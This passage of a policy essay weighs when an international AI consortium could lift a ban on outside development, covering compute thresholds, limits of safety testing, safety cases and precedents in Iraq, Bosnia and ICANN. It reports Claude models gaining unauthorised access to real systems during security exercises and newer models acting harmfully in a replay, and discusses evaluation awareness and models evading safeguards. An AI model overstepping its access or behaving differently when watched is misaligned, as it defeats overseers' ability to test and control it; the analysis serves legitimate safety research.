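Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes a third position in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people should not, at least for now, build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and should instead develop powerful AI tools that remain under human control. The restriction would apply to an international laboratory too.

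Members could then open the development of tools to everyone while keeping a ban on autonomous superintelligence that also applied to the consortium. Bostrom's 2019 paper offers some support for this. He thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that giving up particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. One of his examples is enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to produce.

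A ban on everyone also removes the risk of theft that a monopoly creates, because a model that nobody has trained has no weights to steal. But the world would forgo whatever only superintelligence could provide, including help defending against a secret project that succeeded. Members would also need to draw a firm line between tools and autonomous systems, even though developers can often turn a tool into an autonomous system by adding software.

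### How long could a ban hold?

Both a permanent monopoly and a permanent prohibition depend on stopping outsiders, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective at this every year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, it falls from C₀ to C₁ in ln(C₀/C₁) / ln k years. A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, the limit in Forethought's draft, would need a thousandfold reduction to reach the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. That would take about 6.3 years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 3.9 years if it fell sixfold.

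The actual rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At those rates, the thousandfold fall would take about four to twelve years. The paper measured how well models predict text, so its figures may not carry over to the abilities that worry governments. Its data also end before developers began training models intensively to reason, and AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress. A sixfold yearly fall is therefore a reasonable case to plan for, though it lies outside the paper's range.

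A low limit on training compute leaves little margin. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, developers could train one under the 10^24 limit after about 15 months.

The MIRI draft would also let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Each chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The table shows when that much computation would be enough for a capability that now needs 10^27 FLOP.

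| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until a one-year run on 16 unmonitored chips is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 1.8 times | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| 1.2 times | 37.9 | 45.5 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, members would have to lower a training limit of 10^24 FLOP to 10^21 within 6.3 years to compensate. That is below the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. Members would have to inspect more and more ordinary computing, and better chips would make inspection even harder.

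A research ban targets the rate itself. New methods come from people who try many ideas, test the promising ones on large models and publish what works. A ban would remove their funding and journals, and the compute limit would prevent the large tests. If this reduced the yearly fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the threshold would last about 38 years instead of six. The 1.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has tried such a ban on AI research.

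Bostrom's 2019 paper gives reasons to expect leaks. He imagines a world where anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a government that closes the physics departments to hide the fact. The dismissed physicists wonder what the secret is, some work it out, and scientists abroad discover it independently. He concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. AI researchers already know far more than those physicists would, and a consortium that continued building would keep making discoveries that could leak.

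If dangerous training can eventually be done on ordinary computers, enforcing the ban would require monitoring individuals. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output in total. A permanent ban might therefore be affordable, but most people would not want to live under the surveillance it would require.

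The consortium might instead rely on its own stronger AI to defend against whatever outsiders build. If those defences worked, outsiders' models would be less dangerous and the case for banning them would be weaker. Otherwise, the consortium would still need the ban when it had become hardest to enforce.

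## What evidence would show that alignment is solved well enough?

If the consortium announced that it had solved alignment, the announcement could mean any of these things:

- a particular model is safe in the use planned for it;
- the method that made it safe will also work on stronger models;
- other developers will apply the method correctly, including those short of time or money.

The consortium can release a model if it is safe, and can build a stronger one if the method works on stronger models. Neither is a reason to let anyone else build, because the ban exists to stop developers who might be less careful than the consortium. Members should lift the ban only on evidence about how those developers would behave.

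That evidence would be of little use if the method failed on stronger models, because competitors would soon train systems stronger than any the consortium had tested. Members would therefore have to establish all three claims before opening the field to competitors, but most research so far concerns the model or the method.

### Would outsiders use the method?

Developers would probably adopt an alignment method voluntarily if it added little to the cost of training. But if it added 30% to the computation for a training run, a competitor that skipped it could do a run 30% larger on the same budget, and might take customers from the developers that complied. Fines could cancel this advantage, but only if inspectors could tell who had skipped the method.

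Checking that a developer has used an alignment method correctly is easiest if inspectors can tell from the finished model how the developer trained it. If they can tell only from the training records, they have to watch the training or trust the records. If correct use depends on researchers' judgement at many points, even complete records may not be enough to tell.

The method also has to work when other developers use it. The consortium's researchers may have learned over the years to notice when training is going wrong, but not written down everything they learned. Another developer may use a different model design, which would require untested changes to the method.

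Members could test this before lifting the ban. They could give the written method to independent teams, hold them to the budgets and deadlines that competing companies face, and have a separate group search the resulting models for failures. The teams would need secure premises and an exemption from the ban.

### What a clean test result proves

Behavioural testing means giving a model many tasks and counting failures. Suppose it completes n independent tasks without one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

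(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Engineers have long used this kind of test for mechanical and electrical parts, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that people use a billion times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Failures a day if the rate is just below this |
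|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a million requires three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. If each trial is a day's work by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, three million trials take more than 8,000 years of machine time, though testers can run many copies at once.

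The formula assumes independent trials. If testers run 1,000 scenarios in 3,000 wordings each, and the model always treats the different wordings alike, the three million results are only as informative as 1,000 trials, and the bound is 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published zero or near-zero results from one document per developer. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula.

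A clean result also covers only conditions like those in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a partial correction in which testers sort the cases into classes, estimate how often each class will occur in real use, and reweight the results to match. If 30,000 of the three million trials simulate emergencies, the model's failure rate in an emergency could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Reweighting doesn't help with situations that never appeared in the tests, such as a much stronger model or a developer who has never used the method.

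*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a rule that bounds the total probability of failures not yet seen and ends testing once that bound is low enough. The guarantee holds whenever testing stops, even if testers watch the results and stop when they look good. But the rule assumes that every input comes independently from one fixed distribution, and opening the field to new developers would change that distribution.

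Testing cannot rule out very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any testing budget there is a harm rate below which a clean result provides almost no information. For example, if testers run 100,000 trials, a model that causes a disaster once in ten million uses will pass 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe model. The paper concludes that larger benchmarks are pointless for harms this rare and that other kinds of evidence are needed.

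The trial with independent teams has the same statistical limit. If 20 teams applied the method and all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per team would still be 14%. Such a trial could show members that the method was badly explained or easy to misuse, but not that catastrophic mistakes were rare.

Random testing also gives little evidence of how a model will respond to people who search for weaknesses. In a 2025 experiment that Finke describes, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic paid testers to make a protected model produce harmful output on ten test cases. In 3,000 hours of work, no tester succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

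Developers who know the test can tune a model to pass it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Test results then no longer show how the model will behave in real use, however many trials are run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that people may misuse these certificates as unconditional safety claims, although the certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

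### Years without an accident

A track record avoids some of these problems because it comes from real use. But catastrophes are meant to be so rare that their absence proves little. After ten years without one, members could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 26% a year. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1% a year, they would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.

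Smaller accidents are more informative because there are more of them. Finke cites 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. A fall in such numbers would be encouraging, but Finke considers it weak evidence that development would stay safe without restrictions, since the fall would have happened while they were in force. People who wanted to preserve the ban could also cause incidents on purpose.

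Unlike laboratory tests, a track record can show how companies behave. Companies outside the consortium would still train smaller, permitted models, and members could see whether those companies followed safety rules, reported accidents and kept honest records. A company that cheats on small models is unlikely to become careful with large ones. Good conduct with small models is weaker evidence, because the reward for cutting corners grows with the power of the model.

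### Explaining or proving what a model does

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some, including Chris Olah and Nelson Elhage, look for "features", distinct concepts that make up the computation behind an output. Finke suggests that a treaty could require that researchers be able to explain the outputs of a model above some level of ability through a complete set of understandable features.

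This could help with evaluation awareness, since researchers might be able to tell whether a model behaves well because it has suitable aims or because it has detected that it is being tested. Inspectors could use the same tools on an outside developer's model, if the tools worked on its design. But an explanation that covers 99% of a model's computation may omit the part that matters, and Finke says researchers have no agreed way to turn completeness into a precise condition.

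Mathematical guarantees would be stronger evidence. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers use interpretability to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, rewrite them as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets stated safety requirements. A 2024 overview by David Dalrymple and colleagues describes a wider family of such methods, which need a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model.

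Proofs of this kind would be especially useful for ending a monopoly. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one can be quick and requires no trust in whoever produced it. An inspector could require the proof from every developer and refuse a licence to anyone without it. This would give strong evidence that developers outside the consortium were using the method, which is very hard to establish by testing.

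But a proof covers only what its authors specify. Nobody has a precise definition of "does not harm people", and a proof about a simplified world may not hold in the real one. The proof would also need to cover the version in use, because an owner could alter the model afterwards. Finke reports that many people in the industry treat provably safe AI as intractable. He adds that provable systems should deliver a good share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Otherwise, developers would have a strong reason to avoid them.

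### A safety case with a number in it

No single kind of evidence is enough, so members could ask for a safety case that combines several. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that companies in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers took up the idea. For a centralised AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends formal checkpoints at which developers must present a safety case before continuing. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

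A simple safety case might divide the risk into steps. Suppose that a model attempts serious harm in 1 of 1,000 deployments, that safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100, and that people fail to contain 1 in 10 of the missed attempts. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million per deployment. The calculation is correct only if the later figures still hold once an attempt occurs. A model capable of planning serious harm may also be capable of evading the safeguards. If it always evaded them, the risk would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even though testers might have measured each figure correctly under ordinary conditions.

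A numerical limit at least forces people to state how much risk they accept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies an example from the AI Futures Project, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Over a year, that adds up to about 11% for one company. If 20 independent companies each ran the maximum risk allowed, the total would be about 91%. To keep the world's total risk below 1% a year, members would have to limit each of the 20 to about 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000. A safety case strong enough to let one developer proceed could therefore be far too weak to justify opening development to many.

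Nobody can measure whether a developer meets such a limit. A company would need 25 years without a catastrophe to demonstrate a monthly risk below 1%, so assessors would have to rely on judgement. Their estimates might differ by a factor of ten or more, and writing a number into a treaty would not remove that disagreement.

AI companies' published safety frameworks contain parts of a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that the frameworks generally named dangerous capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, but that the thresholds were often vague. Only xAI's framework specified which benchmarks the company would use, and it did not give the scores that would trigger a response. Finke urges companies to turn their necessary conditions for releasing a model into sufficient ones that a treaty could adopt.

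Safety cases also go out of date. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI planned new evaluations whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind whenever it grew sixfold. An open field with 20 developers would produce a stream of new models, each needing its own safety case. Before lifting exclusivity, members would therefore need a safety case for the licensing system as a whole, including its ability to catch a developer whose case was wrong.

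### A consensus of scientists

Members might let scientists weigh all this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the step. Five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time have signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

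The statement calls for a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is stricter than a consensus that it *can* be, because it also depends on who builds it. The statement doesn't say whether it means one international project or many competing developers. Scientists could reasonably agree that a single careful laboratory would succeed and still expect an open race to end badly, so a treaty would have to require that they be asked specifically about safety under open competition.

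The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that he could not see how existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, agreed that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. He signed the statement anyway, because he takes "safe" to mean that the risk is acceptably low, as with most other technologies. This reading is sensible, but it shifts the disagreement to how much risk is acceptable, a question on which scientists have no special authority.

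Finke considers two questions that a council of experts could answer. The first is how likely a catastrophe would be over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the experts' answer because they cared more about unemployment or were more cautious than the experts. The second is whether researchers have solved a list of specific technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. This is easier to verify, but somebody must first know that the listed problems are the right ones.

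A consensus would be a long way off today. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also suggests a consensus on alignment methods as a condition. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Finke expects that a survey on the most promising safety methods would currently produce many contradictory answers.

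Experts can also agree and be wrong. If most researchers rely on the same benchmarks, and those benchmarks all miss the same flaw, the agreement of a thousand experts is little more evidence than the opinion of one. Members should therefore ask what evidence the consensus is based on, and whether people who tried hard to disprove it had access to the models.

Public support is easier to measure, though polls have mostly asked about the ban. In a poll accompanying *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% of respondents favoured prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. A government would need a new poll to learn whether people accepted the scientists' verdict, which some might still reject.

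### What current models can show

Current models do not meet any of these standards, and some of the best evidence for this comes from developers' own reports. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

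An average failure rate can be extremely low even when failures are common in the conditions that provoke them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other incident as serious, a rate of fewer than one per 100 million. But very few of those transcripts involved a comparable situation. When Anthropic built a test modelled on the incidents, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time.

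Evaluation awareness makes even the 30% hard to interpret. In a simulated replay of the most serious incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In a real system, they might have behaved better, or they might have wrongly called it simulated and done the same things. Anthropic says that building tests that show how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem. Human and automated oversight catches much misbehaviour, but not yet reliably enough to make up for the lack of such tests.

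*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a more encouraging result. It tested whether AI agents could do alignment research. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. They read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to improve the next attempt.

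The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% on a benchmark would close 75% of the gap to 100%. For each problem, the researchers took the geometric mean of a method's scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

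According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates how good the winning method is.

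These results are only partial evidence that a particular model is safe. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%, so more than a quarter of the gap remained in a model already on sale. However, the audit is designed to provoke bad behaviour and does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

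The experiments give more evidence about whether a method works on stronger models, but the steps up in capability were small. A model 4.7 times larger is still very far from superintelligence, and Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it helped to align, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI capabilities. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which developers routinely use to increase a model's abilities.

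The study's methods would be cheap for other developers to adopt. An agent cost about $4 an hour, the data for Opus 4.8 came to about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic published the agents' research software. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer in a hurry could do the same, get an excellent score and believe that its model was safe.

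All ten problems were ones that researchers already knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other AIs notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. The consortium could therefore automate the measurable part of the problem, see every score improve, and announce success too soon.

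### Which mistake costs more?

Lifting exclusivity too early could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while waiting too long may prolong slower progress and concentrated power more than necessary. Such a delay still does less harm than a complete halt, because the consortium can share its results in the meantime.

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, B the cost of keeping the monopoly for another year, and d the amount by which that year would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if

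d × L > B.

If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay, members should wait whenever another year lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. No available test can detect a change that small. The evidence will therefore usually be inconclusive, and the decision will depend on which side has the burden of proof.

Scher and colleagues would place the burden of proof on those who want to develop superintelligence. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They admit that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would create some risk of authoritarian control, but they consider a race worse.

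Governments may weigh the two mistakes differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from catastrophe at C. In a simplified version, a state that is sure to win and would gain nothing by pausing should race if the risk is below 1/(1 + C). That threshold is 9% if C is 10 and 0.1% if C is 1,000. In some versions of the full model, the leading state prefers to pause while the state behind prefers to race. Members of a consortium could likewise agree on the facts and still demand different amounts of evidence.

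How long members should be prepared to wait depends on how quickly research reduces the danger, which Gan notes nobody has measured. In his main scenario, the final model is 57 times too dangerous for the monthly risk limit, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. This takes about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and a rival's progress allows the developer 30 months in total. If safety research were only half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the developer could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline. An effective ban would remove the rival and much of the time pressure. Members could use the extra time to measure how fast serious failures decline and whether the improvement persists as models grow. Hastings-Woodhouse considers such persistence a sign that alignment is relatively easy.

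The burden of proof should fall on those who want to open AGI development to others, as long as mistakes are irreversible and the members can still control the consortium. It should be heaviest for publishing the weights of a powerful model, which nobody can recall, and lighter for steps that members can undo. If the members begin to lose control of the consortium, delay becomes dangerous as well, and they may have to accept weaker evidence.

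Outsiders could not meet this burden alone, because the ban would forbid them to build the models needed to demonstrate their competence. The consortium would hold the models and the test results, but it would lose its monopoly if the results were good. Members would therefore need to require the consortium to run trials with outside teams and open the results to independent examiners. Otherwise, it could keep its monopoly by never collecting the evidence.

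## What evidence would show that governance is stable enough?

Solving alignment would not prevent deliberate misuse. Scher and colleagues describe several dangers from AI that obeys its users. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and governments could use it for mass surveillance and propaganda. Rapid automation could destabilise economies, and AI that weakened nuclear deterrence could tempt states to strike first. Ending exclusivity would also make the weights of powerful models easier to steal, because more organisations would hold them.

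Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive these dangers, unlike a loss of control to AI. Members should therefore demand less evidence about these dangers than about loss of control. Near-certainty is a reasonable standard for a step that might end in extinction, but if members applied it to unemployment, the monopoly would probably never end.

### Which problems does the monopoly reduce?

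Keeping the ban until a problem is solved makes sense only if the ban reduces that problem. The consortium's own models could replace workers as easily as a competitor's, so exclusivity protects jobs only if the consortium deliberately releases its systems slowly. Concentrated power is an even weaker reason to keep the ban, because the consortium's monopoly itself concentrates power.

The table applies this test and suggests something that members could observe in each case.

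| Remaining problem | Does exclusivity reduce it? | What members could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, by limiting who can supply powerful models | How quickly authorities trace a simulated attack and shut off the model |
| Theft of weights | Yes, since there are fewer places to steal from | Whether expert teams can steal decoy weights from would-be developers |
| Secret projects | Yes, since any large training run outside the consortium is a violation | The share of deliberately hidden chip clusters that inspectors find |
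| Careless developers | Yes, while the ban keeps them out | Whether licensing authorities stop unsafe projects and companies obey |
| Mass unemployment | Only if the consortium releases its systems slowly | Whether displaced workers receive an income and find other work |
| Concentrated power | No, and it may make the problem worse | How much computing power one government or company controls, and whether courts can overrule it |
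| Unstable relations between states | Partly, by suspending the race | Whether rival states admit each other's inspectors and answer emergency calls |

The first four problems are the best candidates for sunset conditions. Members would still have to deal with the others, but could do so with or without the ban.

### Testing the institutions in advance

Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Members could test such a system by having a separate team hide chip clusters and counting how many the inspectors found. As with failure-free tests, a perfect score would prove only so much. Finding ten out of ten would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate was above 74%, and finding 30 out of 30 that it was above 90%. Both figures assume that the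 team hid its clusters as well as a determined government would.

Inspectors must also detect a project early enough for it to be stopped before it succeeds. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so one could be built and put into use between yearly inspections.

Enforcing the ban well would not prove that inspectors were ready to enforce licensing. Finke expects that verifying the restrictions and verifying the conditions for relaxing them may need quite different mechanisms. Inspectors can treat any large training run outside the consortium as a violation while the ban is in force, but under licensing they would have to tell a safe run from an unsafe one.

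A licensing authority needs legal powers to refuse a licence, halt a training run and seize chips. Members could check the law for these powers, but they would also want to know whether the authority would use them against a rich company. The authority could practise on the smaller models that companies may train during the monopoly. If it refused no licences, the applicants might all have been careful, or the authority might be weak. Members could find out which by submitting some applications with serious, concealed defects.

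Security has to hold at every developer, because a thief can target the weakest. If each of 20 developers had a 95% chance of keeping its model weights safe for a year, and the risks were independent, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be 36%. An emergency drill could show whether authorities can shut down a model running in known data centres, but not whether they could stop stolen copies running elsewhere.

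Relations between states are much harder to test. Finke says that more accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. "Stable relations" is close to what members care about, but they could argue for years over whether they had achieved it. They could easily check that nobody had refused an inspection for five years, but two countries might cooperate on inspections while preparing for war. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, then national sovereignty, then verifiability.

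Finke found no treaty with specific criteria for when it should end, so the nearest precedents are temporary powers that one government or international body held over others until it judged them ready.

### Iraq and the League of Nations

After the First World War, the League of Nations gave the victorious powers mandates to govern former German and Ottoman territories. Britain received Iraq and was supposed to assist it until the country could "stand alone", a phrase the League did not define.

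Britain first promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. In 1929 it dropped the condition. The League's Council then asked the Permanent Mandates Commission, the expert panel that supervised the mandates, which conditions should apply to any territory and whether Iraq was fit for independence. The Commission took up the general conditions in June 1931, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931). It decided that a territory needed:

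- a settled government and an administration that could run essential services;
- the ability to preserve its territory and independence;
- the ability to keep the peace throughout the country;
- enough revenue for the normal needs of government;
- laws and courts that gave equal justice to everyone.

The new state also had to guarantee the rights of minorities and foreigners, respect freedom of conscience and honour the debts and treaties it inherited.

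Someone with access to the accounts could check the revenue. Whether government was "settled" and justice equal was a matter of judgement, and the Commission had little independent evidence. It sent no inspectors to mandated territories and relied heavily on reports from the governing power. Britain wanted to end the mandate, and its 1930 alliance with Iraq would let it keep air bases there afterwards. The British High Commissioner told the Commission that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of its confidence. The Commission said it could not have contemplated ending the mandate without this assurance.

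The League of Nations' Mandates Commission gave its opinion in a special report on "the emancipation of Iraq", which appears in the League's *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931). It recommended independence as long as Iraq accepted safeguards for minorities, as JTA's *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission* reported. British Official Wireless' *Britain's Iraq Mandate* called the protection of minorities one of the most important conditions. Iraq made the required declaration in May 1932 and joined the League that October.

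In August 1933, Iraqi soldiers killed hundreds of Assyrian Christians, a minority the guarantees were meant to protect. The League debated the massacre but had no procedure for restoring the mandate.

Iraq's government wanted the mandate to end, so it was willing to sign promises, but this did not ensure that it would keep them. Britain had chosen the year of independence before the Commission wrote the test, so politics largely settled the outcome before anyone collected the evidence. The conditions mainly affected which promises Iraq had to make.

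### Bosnia's seven requirements

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, by contrast, conditions have kept a temporary power in place for 18 years. The High Representative oversees the civilian side of the Dayton agreement, which ended the country's war in 1995, and can impose laws and dismiss officials. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and international organisations, chooses the High Representative through its Steering Board.

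The Board had planned to close the office in June 2008. That February, days after Kosovo declared independence from Serbia, it decided it could not confirm the closure. Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure* (2008) reported that the Board had replaced the date with conditions. That year, a speaker at the OSCE, a European security organisation, described the new objectives as "explicit, state-building yet achievable".

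The Peace Implementation Council (2008) set five objectives and two further conditions, now known as the "5+2" agenda. The objectives were:

- an "acceptable and sustainable" division of state property between the levels of government;
- a similar settlement for defence property;
- completion of the arbitration award for Brčko, a disputed district;
- fiscal sustainability;
- entrenchment of the rule of law.

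Bosnia also had to sign an association agreement with the European Union and receive a "positive assessment" from the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement.

The association agreement was the easiest condition to verify, since a country has either signed or not. Bosnia signed on 16 June 2008, according to the Office of the High Representative (OHR 2008). The positive assessment depends on the Board's opinion, and it is unclear even what the Board must assess. OHR's *33rd Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* describes the condition as political and security stability "in the country and neighbourhood". On that reading, Bosnia could fail because of events in Serbia.

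The rule-of-law objective has grown. In 2008, Bosnia was to demonstrate it by adopting a war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for reforming the justice sector. It adopted all three within about a year. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) instead cites a lack of progress on two other laws, on the courts and on the body that appoints judges and prosecutors. A good reason to ask for more is that a government can adopt a strategy and then ignore it. But if a government meets the listed requirements and new ones are then added, it has less reason to meet the new ones.

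The failure on state property is simpler. The Constitutional Court requires a state-level law, and parliament has not passed one. The office reported no progress between October 2025 and April 2026 and thought a comprehensive solution highly unlikely in the short to medium term. The state's finances remained fragile, and only Brčko showed a generally positive trend.

The office's own summary, OHR's *Agenda 5+2*, blames chronic disagreement among the main parties. They also disagree about closing the office. The government of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the 5+2 agenda should be rejected for good (Škrijelj 2026, *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a*). Denis Bećirović, the Bosniak chair of the country's presidency at the time, asked other countries to keep the office. Neither group has much reason to compromise, because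 those keenest to close the office reject the conditions for closing it, and some of its supporters would lose its protection if Bosnia met them.

Foreign governments are divided too. China and Russia want the office closed, while France, Britain and the United States have traditionally opposed any closing date that ignores the 5+2, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The American position shifted in May, when the United States told the Security Council that the office was never meant to be permanent and that the next High Representative would begin winding it down, as Večernji list's *Schmidt u UN-u potvrdio povlačenje, SAD najavio kraj međunarodne supervizije nad BiH* reported.

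Christian Schmidt, the High Representative, had just announced his resignation. 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина* attributes his departure to pressure from the Trump administration. The Steering Board could not agree on a successor in June, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, became acting High Representative, and in October his office again reported no progress on the 5+2.

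The Board ended another two-day meeting on 2 December (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock after the PIC Session*, 2026), still without a successor. Crishock said he would use the full mandate until members reached consensus, and he called for progress on the 5+2 (N1, *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline, the kind of date the Board gave up in 2008.

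### The internet's address book

The United States had a much narrower power over the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, kept the central records of internet names and numbers under a US government contract. Officials at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, checked changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .com before they took effect.

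The American government had said in 1998 that it would give up its oversight by September 2000 at the latest. It did not. In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had increased foreign objections to its role, the NTIA invited ICANN to organise a plan for the handover. The plan needed broad support from the internet's users and operators, and it had to:

- support the existing model, in which companies, engineers, governments and civil society make policy together;
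- keep the naming system secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of the organisations that relied on the service;
- keep the internet open.

The NTIA also ruled out any plan that gave its role to a government-led or intergovernmental body.

"Openness" is no easier to measure than "settled government". But the NTIA had to judge a written plan for institutions that already did most of the work, which is much easier than judging the condition of a country. Because ICANN wanted the handover, its critics could demand reforms in return. They won the wider community the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors.

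The list of reforms could have grown indefinitely, but the working group on accountability prevented this by dividing its work into two streams. ICANN had to complete or firmly commit to the reforms in the first stream before the handover, and the rest could come later.

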